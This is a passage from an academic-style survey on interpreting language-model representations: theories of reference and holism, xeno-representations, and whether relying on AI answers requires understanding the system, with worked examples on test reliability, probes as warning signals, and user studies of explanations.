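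Their case of a cancer detector that drifts is harder. If the detector gradually starts to respond to something else, it could be making mistakes about cancer or correctly detecting the other thing. Kripke required each step in a chain to preserve reference, so an externalist needs to say when a chain has broken. Another objection is that an output has no content and is only evidence, as a fever is evidence of infection. But a bank that checks SmartCredit's outputs for errors assumes they can be false, which a fever can't be.

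Language models learn most words without labels linking them to things. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that text alone can supply this link. They imagine Luke, who knows nothing about the mathematician Peano except one sentence he has heard. Luke can now refer to Peano, even if the sentence was false, because other people's use of the name traces back to the man. If a language model belongs to the same linguistic community, its word "Peano" refers to him too.

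Critics doubt that a model belongs to the community of speakers who share a word's meaning. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) says that, for Kripke, a speaker can borrow a name only by intending to use it as others do. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that Putnam required a similar intention. It adds that an inherited causal link may not be enough, because a representation may also need a function that makes it correct or incorrect depending on how the world is. Cappelen and Dever think externalist theories were modelled too closely on human speakers and should be made more general. The dispute is therefore partly over whether borrowing a word requires the intention or people just happen to borrow words that way.

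If externalists are right about language models, users can very easily share a word's reference with a model. But sharing a reference doesn't require sharing much knowledge. Luke uses the name "Peano" to refer to the same person as mathematicians do, though he knows little mathematics. Similarly, a user can know that the model's "bank" refers to banks without knowing what information about banks the vector holds.

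Ambiguity also gives the vector a role, even if externalism is true. "Bank" has two histories, one leading to lenders and the other to riversides, and something must determine which of them a particular use belongs to. For a person, it is usually what the speaker had in mind, and for a language model it is presumably the contextualised embedding.

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, use both the inside of a network and its links to the world. They run a network on a set of labelled situations, such as 1,024 images of handwritten digits, and treat each neuron as a source of reasons. The neuron multiplies the probability of each situation by $e$ to the power of its activation there, after which the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The strength with which it supports a proposition $A$ is

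$$D = \tfrac{1}{2} \log \frac{\text{odds of } A \text{ afterwards}}{\text{odds of } A \text{ before}}$$

Suppose two of four images show a 3, and a neuron has an activation of 1 on those two and −1 on the others. The odds that the image shows a 3 rise from 1 to $e^2$, so the neuron supports this with a strength of 1. To check the method, Hornischer and Leitgeb changed the activations of the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against a digit. For nine of the ten digits, this always stopped the network from recognising the digit.

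People supply the labels that give the network's activations their content. Hornischer and Leitgeb mention that one could also label each image with the digit the writer intended, which would matter if someone meant a 1 but wrote what looks like a 7. The same activations would then support somewhat different propositions.

### Relations between words

Holists about meaning think a word's relations to other words determine its meaning. *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (Grindrod, Porter and Hansen, 2024) takes an example from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure. English has the word "mutton" for the meat of a sheep, while French uses "mouton" for both the animal and the meat. "Sheep" and "mouton" therefore differ in what Saussure called value, because English has a separate word for the meat and French does not. Word vectors fit this view well, since they come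 entirely from how words occur with other words.

The standard objection is that holism makes meaning too unstable for people to communicate:

1. If a word's meaning depends on its relations to all other words, a change to one word changes the meaning of every word.
2. Any two people differ in vocabulary or in how they understand some word, so they never mean the same thing by any word.
3. Communication requires the speaker and the hearer to attach the same meaning to a word.
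4. It follows that nobody ever communicates, which is absurd.

The objection seems even stronger for a user and a language model, which learned its words from far more text than anyone could read.

Holists can reply that communication requires only similar meanings. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore, the philosophers who pressed the objection hardest, answered that any two things are similar in some respect, so holists must specify the respect in which meanings are similar. Distance in a vector space does specify one, but it depends on which dimensions the space has and can't be used to compare vectors from spaces with different numbers of dimensions.

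Grindrod and colleagues respond by considering only a vector's position relative to other words, not its absolute position. For example, if "soup" is at (1, 0), "code" is at (0, 1) and "bug", as in "the bug in the soup", is at (0.7, 0.3), turning the whole space by 90 degrees moves them to (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−0.3, 0.7). Every vector has changed, but "bug" is exactly as close to "soup" and to "code" as before. A list of a word's nearest neighbours can also be compared across spaces of different sizes. If a word has the same 100 nearest neighbours in two models, they probably represent it similarly.

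To see how stable these lists are, Grindrod and colleagues built a model from word counts in Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans* (about 522,000 words). They then added a Hemingway story of just under 1,500 words, set in a café, and rebuilt the model. In a larger test, they trained word2vec on 372,194 Wikipedia articles, and again on the same articles plus the entire *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. The last column compares the top neighbours they list for each word.

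| Word | Uses in the original text | Uses in the added text | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| glass (Stein, then Hemingway) | 2 | 5 | 0 of 9 |
| know (Stein, then Hemingway) | 1,405 | 3 | 9 of 9 |
| atomism (Wikipedia, then philosophy) | 9 | 662 | 7 of 10 |
| can (Wikipedia, then philosophy) | – | – | 10 of 10 |

"Glass" moved from near "chandeliers" and "prisms" to near "saucer" and "waiter", which is reasonable for a word that now mostly means something to drink from. All the similarity scores for "know" changed slightly, as the objection predicts. Its score with "understand", for example, rose from 0.95231 to 0.95284. But its neighbours stayed in the same order. Even "atomism" kept most of its neighbours, although it was more than seventy times as frequent in the added text. Some of its change may be due to chance, because word2vec gives slightly different results each time.

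This is a good answer to the claim that any difference destroys shared meaning, but it leaves open how much similarity is enough. Grindrod and colleagues suggest that communication may succeed by degrees. For example, someone agrees to peas for dinner, gets marrowfat peas, and doesn't like them. The two people's meanings of "peas" had always differed a little, but the difference hadn't mattered until then. Alternatively, there may be a threshold, which researchers would have to find by observing when people complain of misunderstandings. Either way, whether a user and a model share a meaning depends on how their exchanges go as well as on the geometry of the embeddings.

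The evidence also doesn't directly test whether a user and a contextualised embedding can share a meaning. The tests compared two versions of a static model. A person has no list of vectors to compare, so a test would need a substitute, such as people's ratings of how similar words are. If context practically always alters a word's meaning, as Grindrod's transformer theory implies, there is also far more to match with contextualised embeddings. A few dominant dimensions can distort the neighbour lists too.

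Two people's words can also be related to each other in the same way but refer to different things. Someone who learned "port" and "starboard" the wrong way round would have almost the same neighbours for each word as a sailor does, but would steer the wrong way. An externalist would say that this person is wrong about what the words refer to, while a pure holist would have trouble finding any mistake.

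### Knowing how signs work

Saussure's ideas also lead to a much less demanding account of what users need. Miletic and Sariyar (2022), in *Explaining Contextualized Word Embeddings in Biomedical Research*, assume the main purpose of explaining an AI system is to produce confidence or trust. They propose to produce it by telling users how language carries meaning, without decoding any vectors.

For Saussure, a sign joins a signifier (a sound or written form) to a signified (a concept). The pairing is arbitrary, and "tree" conveys its concept only because it differs from words such as "bush", "branch" and "trunk". Miletic and Sariyar argue that embeddings capture this system of differences in numbers.

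Miletic and Sariyar apply this to BioBERT, a version of BERT trained further on biomedical text, and the task of assigning standard codes to conditions in clinical notes. Viral pneumonia has such a code, but a program should not assign it for the sentence "The viral pneumonia of her cat had no effect on the patient". They say BioBERT avoids this mistake because its vectors depend on context. They also match BERT's two training tasks to Saussure's two kinds of relation between signs. Filling in a missing word means choosing among the signs that could stand in one place, and judging whether one sentence follows another means combining signs in sequence.

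How much explanation users need depends on whether the goal is confidence or trust. Miletic and Sariyar define confidence as relying on a system without considering the risks or alternatives, and trust as relying on it after considering them. A clinician might gain confidence just from hearing that another hospital already uses the system. A layperson's trust requires a description of the alternatives and a rough idea of how the system works, while an expert's trust requires a full explanation of its inner workings. They conclude that Saussure's theory can help with confidence and lay trust, but that expert trust often requires more. They add that the theory doesn't explain why embeddings work so well.

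The paper is a conceptual analysis, although its subtitle calls it a qualitative investigation. It reports no participants, interviews or measurements of trust, and the sentence about the cat is an illustration, not a test. The idea that clinicians who learn about Saussure become more confident in BioBERT is therefore still a hypothesis.

Even if they do, confidence in this sense isn't a sign of understanding, because it excludes weighing the risks. The explanation would also be true of a poorly trained BioBERT that assigned the cat's pneumonia to the patient. It explains why context can affect a code, but doesn't help a clinician judge whether it did so correctly in a given note.

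Miletic and Sariyar may also be too pessimistic about going further. They say that explaining what the query, key and value tables correspond to is like explaining why the word for trees is "tree" and not some other word. But the experiments on bracket-matching transformers identified some of the information that queries and keys use, at least in very small models.

### Distinctions without a human concept

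A user can't share a meaning with a model if people have no such concept. Pierucci and colleagues call the set of distinctions that a model represents and uses $M$, and the subset that people can adequately relate to their own concepts $H$. What remains is

$$X = M \setminus H$$

They call the members of $X$ xeno-representations. An unfamiliar combination of familiar ideas doesn't qualify. For example, nobody has seen a mermaid, but anyone who knows about women and fish can understand what one is.

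To argue that there is room for such distinctions, Pierucci and colleagues compare the number of possible properties with the number of possible descriptions:

1. At a given point in its computation, a model is in some state, which is a vector. A property is any set of possible states, such as all those in which the model is representing Paris.
2. A description in words, mathematics or code is a finite string of symbols from a fixed alphabet. One could therefore put all possible descriptions in a single numbered list.
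3. If there are infinitely many possible states, Cantor's theorem implies that no numbered list can include every set of states.
4. Some properties therefore have no description.

Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a model has a finite number of possible states, $N$, and $2^N$ properties. One could in principle describe any property by listing the states that have it, but the list could be far too long for anyone to use.

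A thermometer shows both the force of this argument and its limit. If it has 1,000 possible readings, there are $2^{1000}$ (about $10^{301}$) sets of readings, each of which counts as a property. An alphabet of 30 characters allows only about $3 \times 10^{295}$ descriptions of up to 200 characters, so fewer than one property in 300,000 has a description that short. But a thermometer doesn't represent anything mysterious. Nearly all these properties are sets of hundreds of unrelated readings, and nothing in the thermometer treats the readings in such a set alike.

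The argument applies equally to a language model with random weights, so it can't show that training produces xeno-representations. Pierucci and colleagues accept this. They count a structure in the model as a representation only if it systematically tracks some regularity and plays a reproducible part in the computation. Whether trained models have any such structures outside $H$ is, in their view, an empirical question.

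Models learn mainly from human writing, which should favour human categories, but nothing in training requires every useful intermediate step to correspond to a human category. Pierucci and colleagues also argue that the successes of interpretability are a biased sample. A probe, for instance, can only find a property that someone has labelled. This bias explains why researchers might have missed xeno-representations, but it isn't evidence that they exist.

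The experiments they propose would postpone the search for a meaning. Researchers would first look for a structure that recurs across many prompts and datasets, such as a direction or a cluster. They would then change it and measure the effect on some outcome $Y$:

$$P(Y \mid do(Z = z + \delta)) \neq P(Y \mid do(Z = z))$$

Here $Z$ is the candidate structure, $z$ is its normal value, and "do" means the researchers set the value themselves. Changing random directions by the same amount would show whether the effect was specific to the candidate. To guard against chance results, they would choose the candidate and the outcome on one set of data and test them on another. Only then would they try to interpret the structure. It would be a good candidate for $X$ if the structure and its effects stayed stable but attempts to label it gave weak or inconsistent results.

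Pierucci and colleagues offer only hypothetical examples. In one, a single feature responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception to a legal rule, and a late branch that changes a computer program's result. A person might call this "a revised expectation", though the model could be grouping the cases by something more precise. In another, researchers move a model's state gradually from "love" towards Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

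$$z(\alpha) = (1 - \alpha)\, z_{\text{love}} + \alpha\, z_{\text{Gödel}}$$

Any two vectors have a midpoint, so its existence shows nothing. It would be interesting only if the model used it, for example if states near the midpoint had consistent effects on the model's output.

The hardest part would be showing that people lack the concept and not just the right label for it. Labels can be inconsistent because the labelling method is poor, as with the entry of BERT's vectors that seemed to stand for song meanings in one collection and dated events in another. People can also learn new concepts, as English speakers can when they learn to use Russian's separate basic words for lighter and darker blue. A researcher who could predict exactly when a feature would be active, and what it would do, might have acquired the concept by then. Pierucci and colleagues think one could know a feature's triggers,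 neighbours and effects and still be unable to say briefly what it represents. They count this as a kind of understanding without translation.

Cappelen and Dever would probably object earlier, to the inference that a feature has an odd content because its pattern of activity is odd. A feature that responds to promises, cadences and legal exceptions might only be part of how the model produces outputs about ordinary things.

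### What it would take to understand "bank"

A contextualised model assigns a vector to "bank" in the sentence "Lucie wanted a mortgage, but the bank refused". Lucie has dealt with banks all her life but has never heard of an embedding.

An externalist would say that Lucie understands what the vector is about even if she never sees it, provided that the model's word "bank" refers to lenders. On this view, an analyst who knew all the vector's entries but nothing of the practices and history that connect the word to lenders would not understand what it is about.

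For a holist, Lucie's understanding is a matter of degree. It depends on how closely the relations she draws between "bank" and other words match the model's, for example whether both place "lender" and "branch" close to it in this sentence and "shore" far away. The analyst could test this by asking her to rate the similarity of various words and comparing her ratings with the model's. If the model also placed "bank" near technical finance terms she had never met, the two would differ there, perhaps without affecting a conversation about her mortgage.

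Miletic and Sariyar would instead require Lucie to know that "bank" gets its meaning from its differences from other words, and that "mortgage" earlier in the sentence affects the vector for "bank". She could learn this in a few minutes, and it would apply equally to every other word. But she would still not know whether the model had represented this "bank" as a lender or a riverside.

Pierucci and colleagues hold that the answer depends on what else the vector contains. Lucie may grasp the part that corresponds to a lender. If another part affects the model's output but matches no human concept, neither she nor the analyst could say what it means. The analyst could still learn where it is, when it is active and what changes when it is removed.

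## Whether reliance on an answer requires understanding the system

People often rely on things they don't understand. Shen (2022) points out in *Trust in AI* that doctors use electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and that people with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first but gradually stop. Lucie might likewise rely on a model's answer about mortgages without learning what an embedding is.

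The debate is about whether anyone has to look inside the system before Lucie can reasonably act on its answer, or whether a good enough record of past answers will do. Hardly anyone thinks that Lucie herself should read vectors.

### Judging a system by its results

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. Treating it as the goal confuses the problem with only one possible way to solve it. For example, one can find out whether a lender's system rejects women more often than men with the same finances by counting the rejections, without understanding how the system works.

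Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, reports a related argument about medicine from a 2019 paper by London. Doctors have often used effective treatments long before anyone knew why they worked. If a hospital chose a less accurate system because it was easier to explain, some patients' diseases would go undiagnosed.

Shen makes the boldest claim, that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while the ability to run a system at will is both. The argument begins with what Shen calls a trust contract, which specifies the cases a system will face, its tasks, and what counts as success. The question is then how probable success is, given the evidence $B$ about the system's behaviour:

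$$P(\text{the system fulfils the contract} \mid B)$$

Each piece of evidence supports some conclusion about behaviour. If an image classifier gets a photograph right but fails when someone rotates it, for instance, it will probably fail on other rotated photographs. Shen then distinguishes four levels of access to a system:

| Level | What the person can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because they don't know the system exists |
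| 1 | Run it only to a limited extent |
| 2 | Run it at will, without seeing inside |
| 3 | Run it at will and understand how it works |

The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To judge whether a system will fulfil a contract, it is enough to run it on whatever data and tasks one likes. Level 2 allows this, so level 2 is sufficient.
2. Level 3 is level 2 plus an understanding of the inside, so that understanding is not necessary.
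3. Understanding the inside without running the system is not sufficient once the system or the contract becomes complex. Programmers test software even after reading every line of it, and nobody approves a drug on theory alone. For some programs, certain questions about their behaviour have no answer that anyone could work out without running them.
4. On such problems, running the system is therefore necessary.

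Shen grants that inner knowledge can be enough when both the model and the contract are simple, so "necessary" here means necessary for many real problems.

Testing can show a lot about a system's reliability without any information about its vectors. If a system gets 300 randomly chosen cases right, one can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would get all 300 right only about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). This calculation assumes that future cases will come from the same source as the test cases, and that someone knows the right answers to the test cases.

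The first step of Shen's argument depends on those assumptions too. Running a system as often as one likes doesn't show which of its outputs are correct. Shen recognises part of this problem, and distinguishes between estimating a system's success using a sample of the cases it will face and inferring it from other cases. Inference is weaker, and Shen advises pessimism about it because neural networks often learn shortcuts that work in training and fail elsewhere.

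### Reliability as more than a score

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, gives two reasons why a good test score alone can't justify believing that a neural network is reliable. Training can produce many networks that do equally well on the test but behave very differently in use. Rare events, such as financial crashes, may also be much more common in the world than a test set suggests, so that even a large test misses many kinds of them.

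Computational reliabilism tries to supply what the score lacks, still without opening up the system. It adapts a theory of knowledge on which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can say how the process works. In the version that Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, develops for machine learning, someone is justified in believing a system's output if the system is reliable, and it is reliable if it tends to produce true outputs. A tendency covers what the system would do over a suitable range of cases, so it involves more than the past record. Durán lists three kinds of evidence for it:

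- technical performance, such as accuracy, validation against clinical data, and tolerance of a change of domain
- scientific practice, meaning how well the system's design incorporates the theories, concepts and expert knowledge of its field
- acceptance or rejection by a community that debates the system, tests it and tries to replicate its results

Durán compares this with a microscope. People trust what they see through one because its makers used the laws of optics, its users know what to look for, and other scientists can accept or reject an observation.

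The theory's main example is a network that supposedly recognised criminals by their faces. In 2016, Wu and Zhang trained it on about 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people with no convictions. It scored 0.954 out of 1. Durán treats this as about 95% accuracy, but the score is the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen criminal above a randomly chosen non-criminal. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had evidently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

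Durán nevertheless judges the network unreliable. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted body of knowledge links crime to the curve of someone's mouth.

Most people will agree with this verdict, but it fits awkwardly with Durán's definition. If the network tended to give true answers, it would be reliable by that definition, however bad the science behind it. The verdict makes most sense if the missing science is a reason to expect the 95% not to hold for other photographs. For example, the two groups' pictures might have come from different sources, and the network might have learned to recognise the source. Looking inside the network might also have revealed this. Durán thinks that inspecting the network's functions wouldn't justify believing its outputs, but allows that a defender of explanations could use those functions to show that the network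 ignored everything scientifically relevant.

Computational reliabilism therefore gives a user more than a percentage. It relies heavily on experts to judge whether good results in one setting will carry over to another. Sometimes they don't, as with IBM's Watson for Oncology, which Durán mentions. It had some success in the United States, but its recommendations matched those of local doctors in only a fraction of cases in South Korea and Denmark.

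### Answers that someone can check

The inside of a system matters much less when people can verify its answer independently, as Duede also notes. If a model gives 83 and 97 as factors of 8,051, anyone can check this by multiplying them, although finding them would have taken longer.

The same is true of mathematical proofs written for a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. A reader can rely on such a proof whether it came from a mathematician, a language model or chance. The reader still has to trust the checker and confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, which requires some understanding of mathematics but no understanding of the model.

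*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a simpler example from 2026 research by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B. To work out which month is eight months after June, the model turns June into 6, adds 8 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. Researchers had expected it to count round a circle of twelve months, because models are known to have circular representations. Anyone can confirm with a calendar that the answer is February, and it would be just as correct if the model had counted round the circle.

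Few answers are so easy to check, but many can be checked in part. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that an algorithm serves trust better by helping people understand why its decision is correct than by having transparent workings. Suppose a model's output lists a rare disease as a possible diagnosis and a raised level of some substance in the blood as one of its effects. The doctor can order a blood test, and if the test is quick and decisive, how the model arrived at the diagnosis hardly matters. It matters much more if the only test is an operation, or if treatment has to begin before the result comes back.

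### The doctor's unusual case

Queloz and Beckmann, who think that someone does have to look inside, start from a doctor in this position. A model has proposed an intriguing diagnosis for a puzzling patient, and the doctor must decide how far to trust it. They argue that the model's track record won't settle the matter:

1. A score of 95% on a test of medical diagnosis is compatible with heavy use of shortcuts, so it doesn't show that the model will be right about this patient.
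2. The doctor could look instead at the model's record on similar patients.
3. Which patients are similar in the relevant way depends on what is causing the illness.
4. The cause of the illness is what the doctor is asking the model about.

A patient with a fever, a rash and a transplanted kidney can be grouped with other people who have fevers, other people who have rashes, or other transplant patients. The model may have a different track record in each group, and nothing in those records shows which group to use. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that trust in a new case has to rest on the process inside the model that produces its answers, because that process persists from one case to the next.

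They describe this as asking whether the model understands the disease, not whether the doctor understands the model. They use "understands" to mean, roughly, that the model's internal organisation reflects how causes, symptoms and treatments are connected, and controls its answers.

In a 2025 example, Lindsey and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Haiku about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and asked which other symptom to ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances, which is a good answer because the symptoms point to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. An attribution graph indicated that the symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, which then activated features for its other symptoms, rather than the model merely associating words that often occur together in medical texts. When the researchers suppressed the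 preeclampsia features, the model asked about decreased appetite, which fits another possible diagnosis, gallbladder or bile duct trouble.

This is good evidence about one answer, but Queloz and Beckmann say it justifies only local trust, for this type of diagnosis in this type of case.

### Several mechanisms behind one answer

Queloz and Beckmann argue that language models are polyphonic, meaning that many mechanisms of uneven reliability contribute to an answer at the same time. If they are right, a model has no single mechanism for each subject that researchers could examine once and then certify. They compare a model to a jury whose members change every morning. Each new group finds the notes that earlier groups left, some careful and some mistaken, and adds its own. Nobody is in charge, but the jury must give a single verdict on the last day.

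A system can be reliable even if its parts are not. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the total is near 92, while another uses the last digits to work out that it ends in 5. Neither is enough by itself, but together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the school method of carrying the one, so asking a model to explain itself is a poor substitute for examining its computation.

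Some models contain a mechanism that correctly distinguishes valid arguments from invalid ones, but other mechanisms that respond to how plausible the content sounds can outweigh it. Such a model is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruit.

A model may also have more than one mechanism that can perform a task. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could perform a task alone, each time discouraging the reuse of connections from earlier searches. They found several sets that worked and had little in common.

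For these reasons, Queloz and Beckmann ask for more than the discovery of a good mechanism somewhere in the model. They use the term "sound circuitry" for a combination of features and connections that matches the relevant structure of a subject closely enough to give correct answers if it is in control. Before trusting an answer, one would want evidence on four points:

- Presence: the model contains sound circuitry for the task.
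- Recruitment: the case activates it, and activates it correctly.
- Control: it determines the output, and worse mechanisms don't outweigh it.
- Scope: all this holds over a stated range of cases and conditions of use.

A model of taxi routes shows that a system can contain a correct representation without reliably recruiting it. The model was trained on journeys in Manhattan and sometimes made impossible moves, and the researchers who built it concluded that it had not learned the street map. Queloz, Beckmann and a colleague later recovered an accurate map from its activations. The model was losing track of where the taxi was on the map, mainly on trips that were much longer than those in training or had forced detours. A certificate saying only that the model contained a correct map would have been true, but it would not have helped a passenger judge whether to rely on the model for a long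 trip.

Alternative mechanisms also complicate monitoring. When a known mechanism is inactive, another that is just as good may still produce the answer. A monitor that rejects answers whenever the known mechanism is inactive could therefore reject many correct ones.

### Whether inner evidence escapes the problem

Examining the model's mechanism partly raises the same difficulty the doctor has with similar cases. To judge whether the mechanism is sound, someone has to compare it with how the disease works. This is impossible if nobody understands the disease, and a specialist who does understand it may be able to judge the diagnosis without looking at the model.

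Queloz and Beckmann could fairly reply that many illnesses are unfamiliar to the doctor but well described in textbooks. In those cases, it is useful to learn whether the model based its diagnosis on the patient's symptoms or on something irrelevant, such as the name of the hospital. But this helps least with the most unusual patients, for whom the argument was supposed to show that evidence from inside the model is indispensable.

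Evidence from inspecting the model also needs a track record, because someone has to show that the method of inspection gives faithful results. Shen calls this a second trust problem on top of the first. The evidence that a mechanism controls the output comes from cases researchers have examined, so applying it to a new patient again requires judging which cases are similar. Inspecting the model on the new case would remove some of the need for that judgement, provided the method works there.

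The argument against Shen is stronger when it concerns which tests to run. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, recalls Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was actually responding to unintended cues from people nearby. Grzankowski takes this as a warning that tests of behaviour may fail to distinguish understanding from imitation. However, a test of behaviour exposed Hans. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst arranged for the questioner not to know the answer, the horse stopped getting it right. Pfungst didn't need to examine the horse's internal workings to choose this test, but he did need to suspect that it was responding to cues.

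Language models raise the same issue on a larger scale, because there are too many possible shortcuts to test. Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, which it did accurately. When they examined the model's internals, they found that it was using actors' names, which were correlated with one verdict or the other in the training data. Replacing the name often reversed the verdict, and anyone who thought of that test could have run it without examining the internals.

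Shen accepts that interpretability is useful for revealing weaknesses, which it can do with little or no data, as when researchers find that an image classifier identifies chocolate sauce by the spoon next to it. Shen thinks it is much less useful for showing that a system will do well, because even dozens of reassuring findings about its reasoning would not replace a trial. Queloz and Beckmann accept that a system's behaviour provides some evidence about how it works inside. They suggest testing the system on difficult new cases, rewording questions in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, and making changes that should.

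The two positions are therefore closer than they appear. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote treats opacity in medical systems as a problem to the extent that it may undermine efforts to make sure a system works on new patients and to help doctors and machines decide well together. On that view, whether to look inside a system is a practical question that depends on how much doing so would improve decisions.

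### How much a warning signal is worth

An invented example shows how to measure this. Suppose a diagnostic system is right 90% of the time. An expert trains a probe on the system's contextualised embeddings to recognise answers that are likely to be wrong, and it flags 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | All answers |
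|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Share that are right | 56% | 96% | 90% |

Before the signal, every answer had a 90% chance of being right. Now an unflagged answer has a 96% chance and a flagged one only 56%. If a hospital reviews the 160 flagged answers and corrects every mistake, it removes 70 errors, compared with about 16 if it reviewed 160 answers at random.

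The general rule uses odds, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Before the probe is used, the odds that an answer is right are 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. For an unflagged answer, the fraction is 0.9 / 0.3, which raises the odds to 27. For a flagged answer, it is 0.1 / 0.7, which lowers them to about 1.3. If the probe flagged right and wrong answers equally often, the fraction would be 1 and the odds would stay at 9. The probe would then be no help in deciding whether to rely on an answer, even if it came with a clear description of what the model was representing.

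The calculation would also work with a signal from outside the model. For example, one could ask the system the same question in five different wordings and flag the answer if the replies disagreed. If this caught the same errors as the probe, there would be no reason to prefer the probe. An inner signal is worth having when it catches errors that outside tests miss, such as a wrong answer that the model gives confidently to all five wordings of the question. One experiment described earlier gives some reason to hope that probes can do this, because the probe found the correct value in about three quarters of the cases where the model had chosen a wrong one.

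The example also shows why the doctor with the puzzling patient should be careful. Suppose the system is right about only 60% of unusual patients, and the probe still flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. The odds that an answer is right then start at 1.5 instead of 9, so an unflagged answer is right about 82% of the time and a flagged one about 18%. A doctor who still assumed 96% for unflagged answers would be badly misled. The probe's own rates may also change, as happened with the truth probes that failed on questions from a different medical exam. The expert therefore has to measure those rates on unusual patients whose diagnosis later became certain, of whom there may be few.

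### Dividing the work between experts and users

The doctor in this example doesn't need to understand a vector or know what a probe is. An expert can train the probe, measure its rates and arrange for a warning to appear on the screen, but the doctor needs to know what the warning means. If she takes it to mean the answer is wrong, she will discard 90 correct answers in every 1,000.

In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) object to earlier versions of computational reliabilism, which attributed reliability to the computer's process alone. They argue that the whole process that ends in a person's belief has to be reliable, including how the person interprets the output. When a robot's camera labels something "door, 100%", a beginner may conclude that it is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious.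 The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person but not for another.

Their main example is a rescue robot that maps radiation for the police. The map covers radiation from solid objects, so it may mislead an officer in a laboratory where the source isn't solid. Gamma rays can also mask alpha or beta rays, which the map then doesn't show. The officer has to know these limits to use the map safely, and can learn them in training without studying the robot's software.

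Schmidt and Blatt also argue that answers must be more reliable when the stakes are higher. In the invented example, if answers needed at least a 95% chance of being right, the doctor could act on unflagged answers, which she couldn't do without the signal. If a mistake could kill the patient and the required chance were 99%, she would have to seek confirmation for every answer.

Most users can't assess a system's reliability themselves. Hundreds of developers may have worked on the robot's components, and a police officer can't examine all their work. Shen proposes that developers prepare the evidence and users weigh it, much as lawyers present a case to a jury. The comparison has a weakness, since a jury hears from lawyers on both sides. Schmidt and Blatt would give the task to independent certifiers, who work to recognised standards and under public scrutiny. The certifiers would check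 both the system and how well people and the system work together.

Anyone certifying a system would need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, which describes the system's main parts, how these interact, the problems its developers foresee and the developers' responses to them. Without it, a certifier would have little idea where errors might come from. Computational reliabilism therefore requires some knowledge of the system's internals, though far less than would be needed to explain every output.

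Users' ability to question a system also matters to the people who rely on those users. Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, define trust as relying on something with little or no monitoring. They doubt that explanations add to a doctor's justified trust in a system, but think they may add to patients' trust in the doctor and the system together. A patient has more reason to trust the pair if the doctor can catch the system's mistakes, so Ferrario and Loi say the public must trust the users of AI not to trust it completely. Explanations can add to patients' trust in this way only if they help doctors catch mistakes. Buijsman similarly argues that a system's accuracy guarantees good decisions only if people follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

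Even a perfectly calibrated warning wouldn't explain a decision to the person it affects. In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues argue that in some high-stakes areas a system's reliability doesn't morally justify acting on its results. If SmartCredit is right about 96% of the applicants it rejects, the bank may have good grounds to believe that Lucie is a high risk, but she can still ask why it turned her down. Shen notes that US law requires lenders to identify the main factors behind a credit score when they refuse credit. Buijsman proposes giving opaque systems a supporting role, so that a person makes the decision and can explain it without referring to the system. Lucie would then get reasons about her income and debts that she could dispute.

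## What users do when shown a system's representations or explanations

Researchers can test whether explanations help people follow a system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. They show several groups the same set of the system's answers with different explanations and compare what each group does.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four such experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression model, which multiplies each fact about an apartment by a fixed amount and adds up the results. Some participants saw these amounts, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two facts or eight, but both versions predicted the same price for all but one of the apartments,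 so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the workings of the two-fact model were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they had evidently understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact model. Participants would on average have done better to copy the model, because it was more accurate than they were.

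The model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. Everyone could see the number of rooms, and some people could also see the model's workings, including how much each bathroom added to the price. More surprisingly, these people corrected the price less than those who saw only the prediction. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result.

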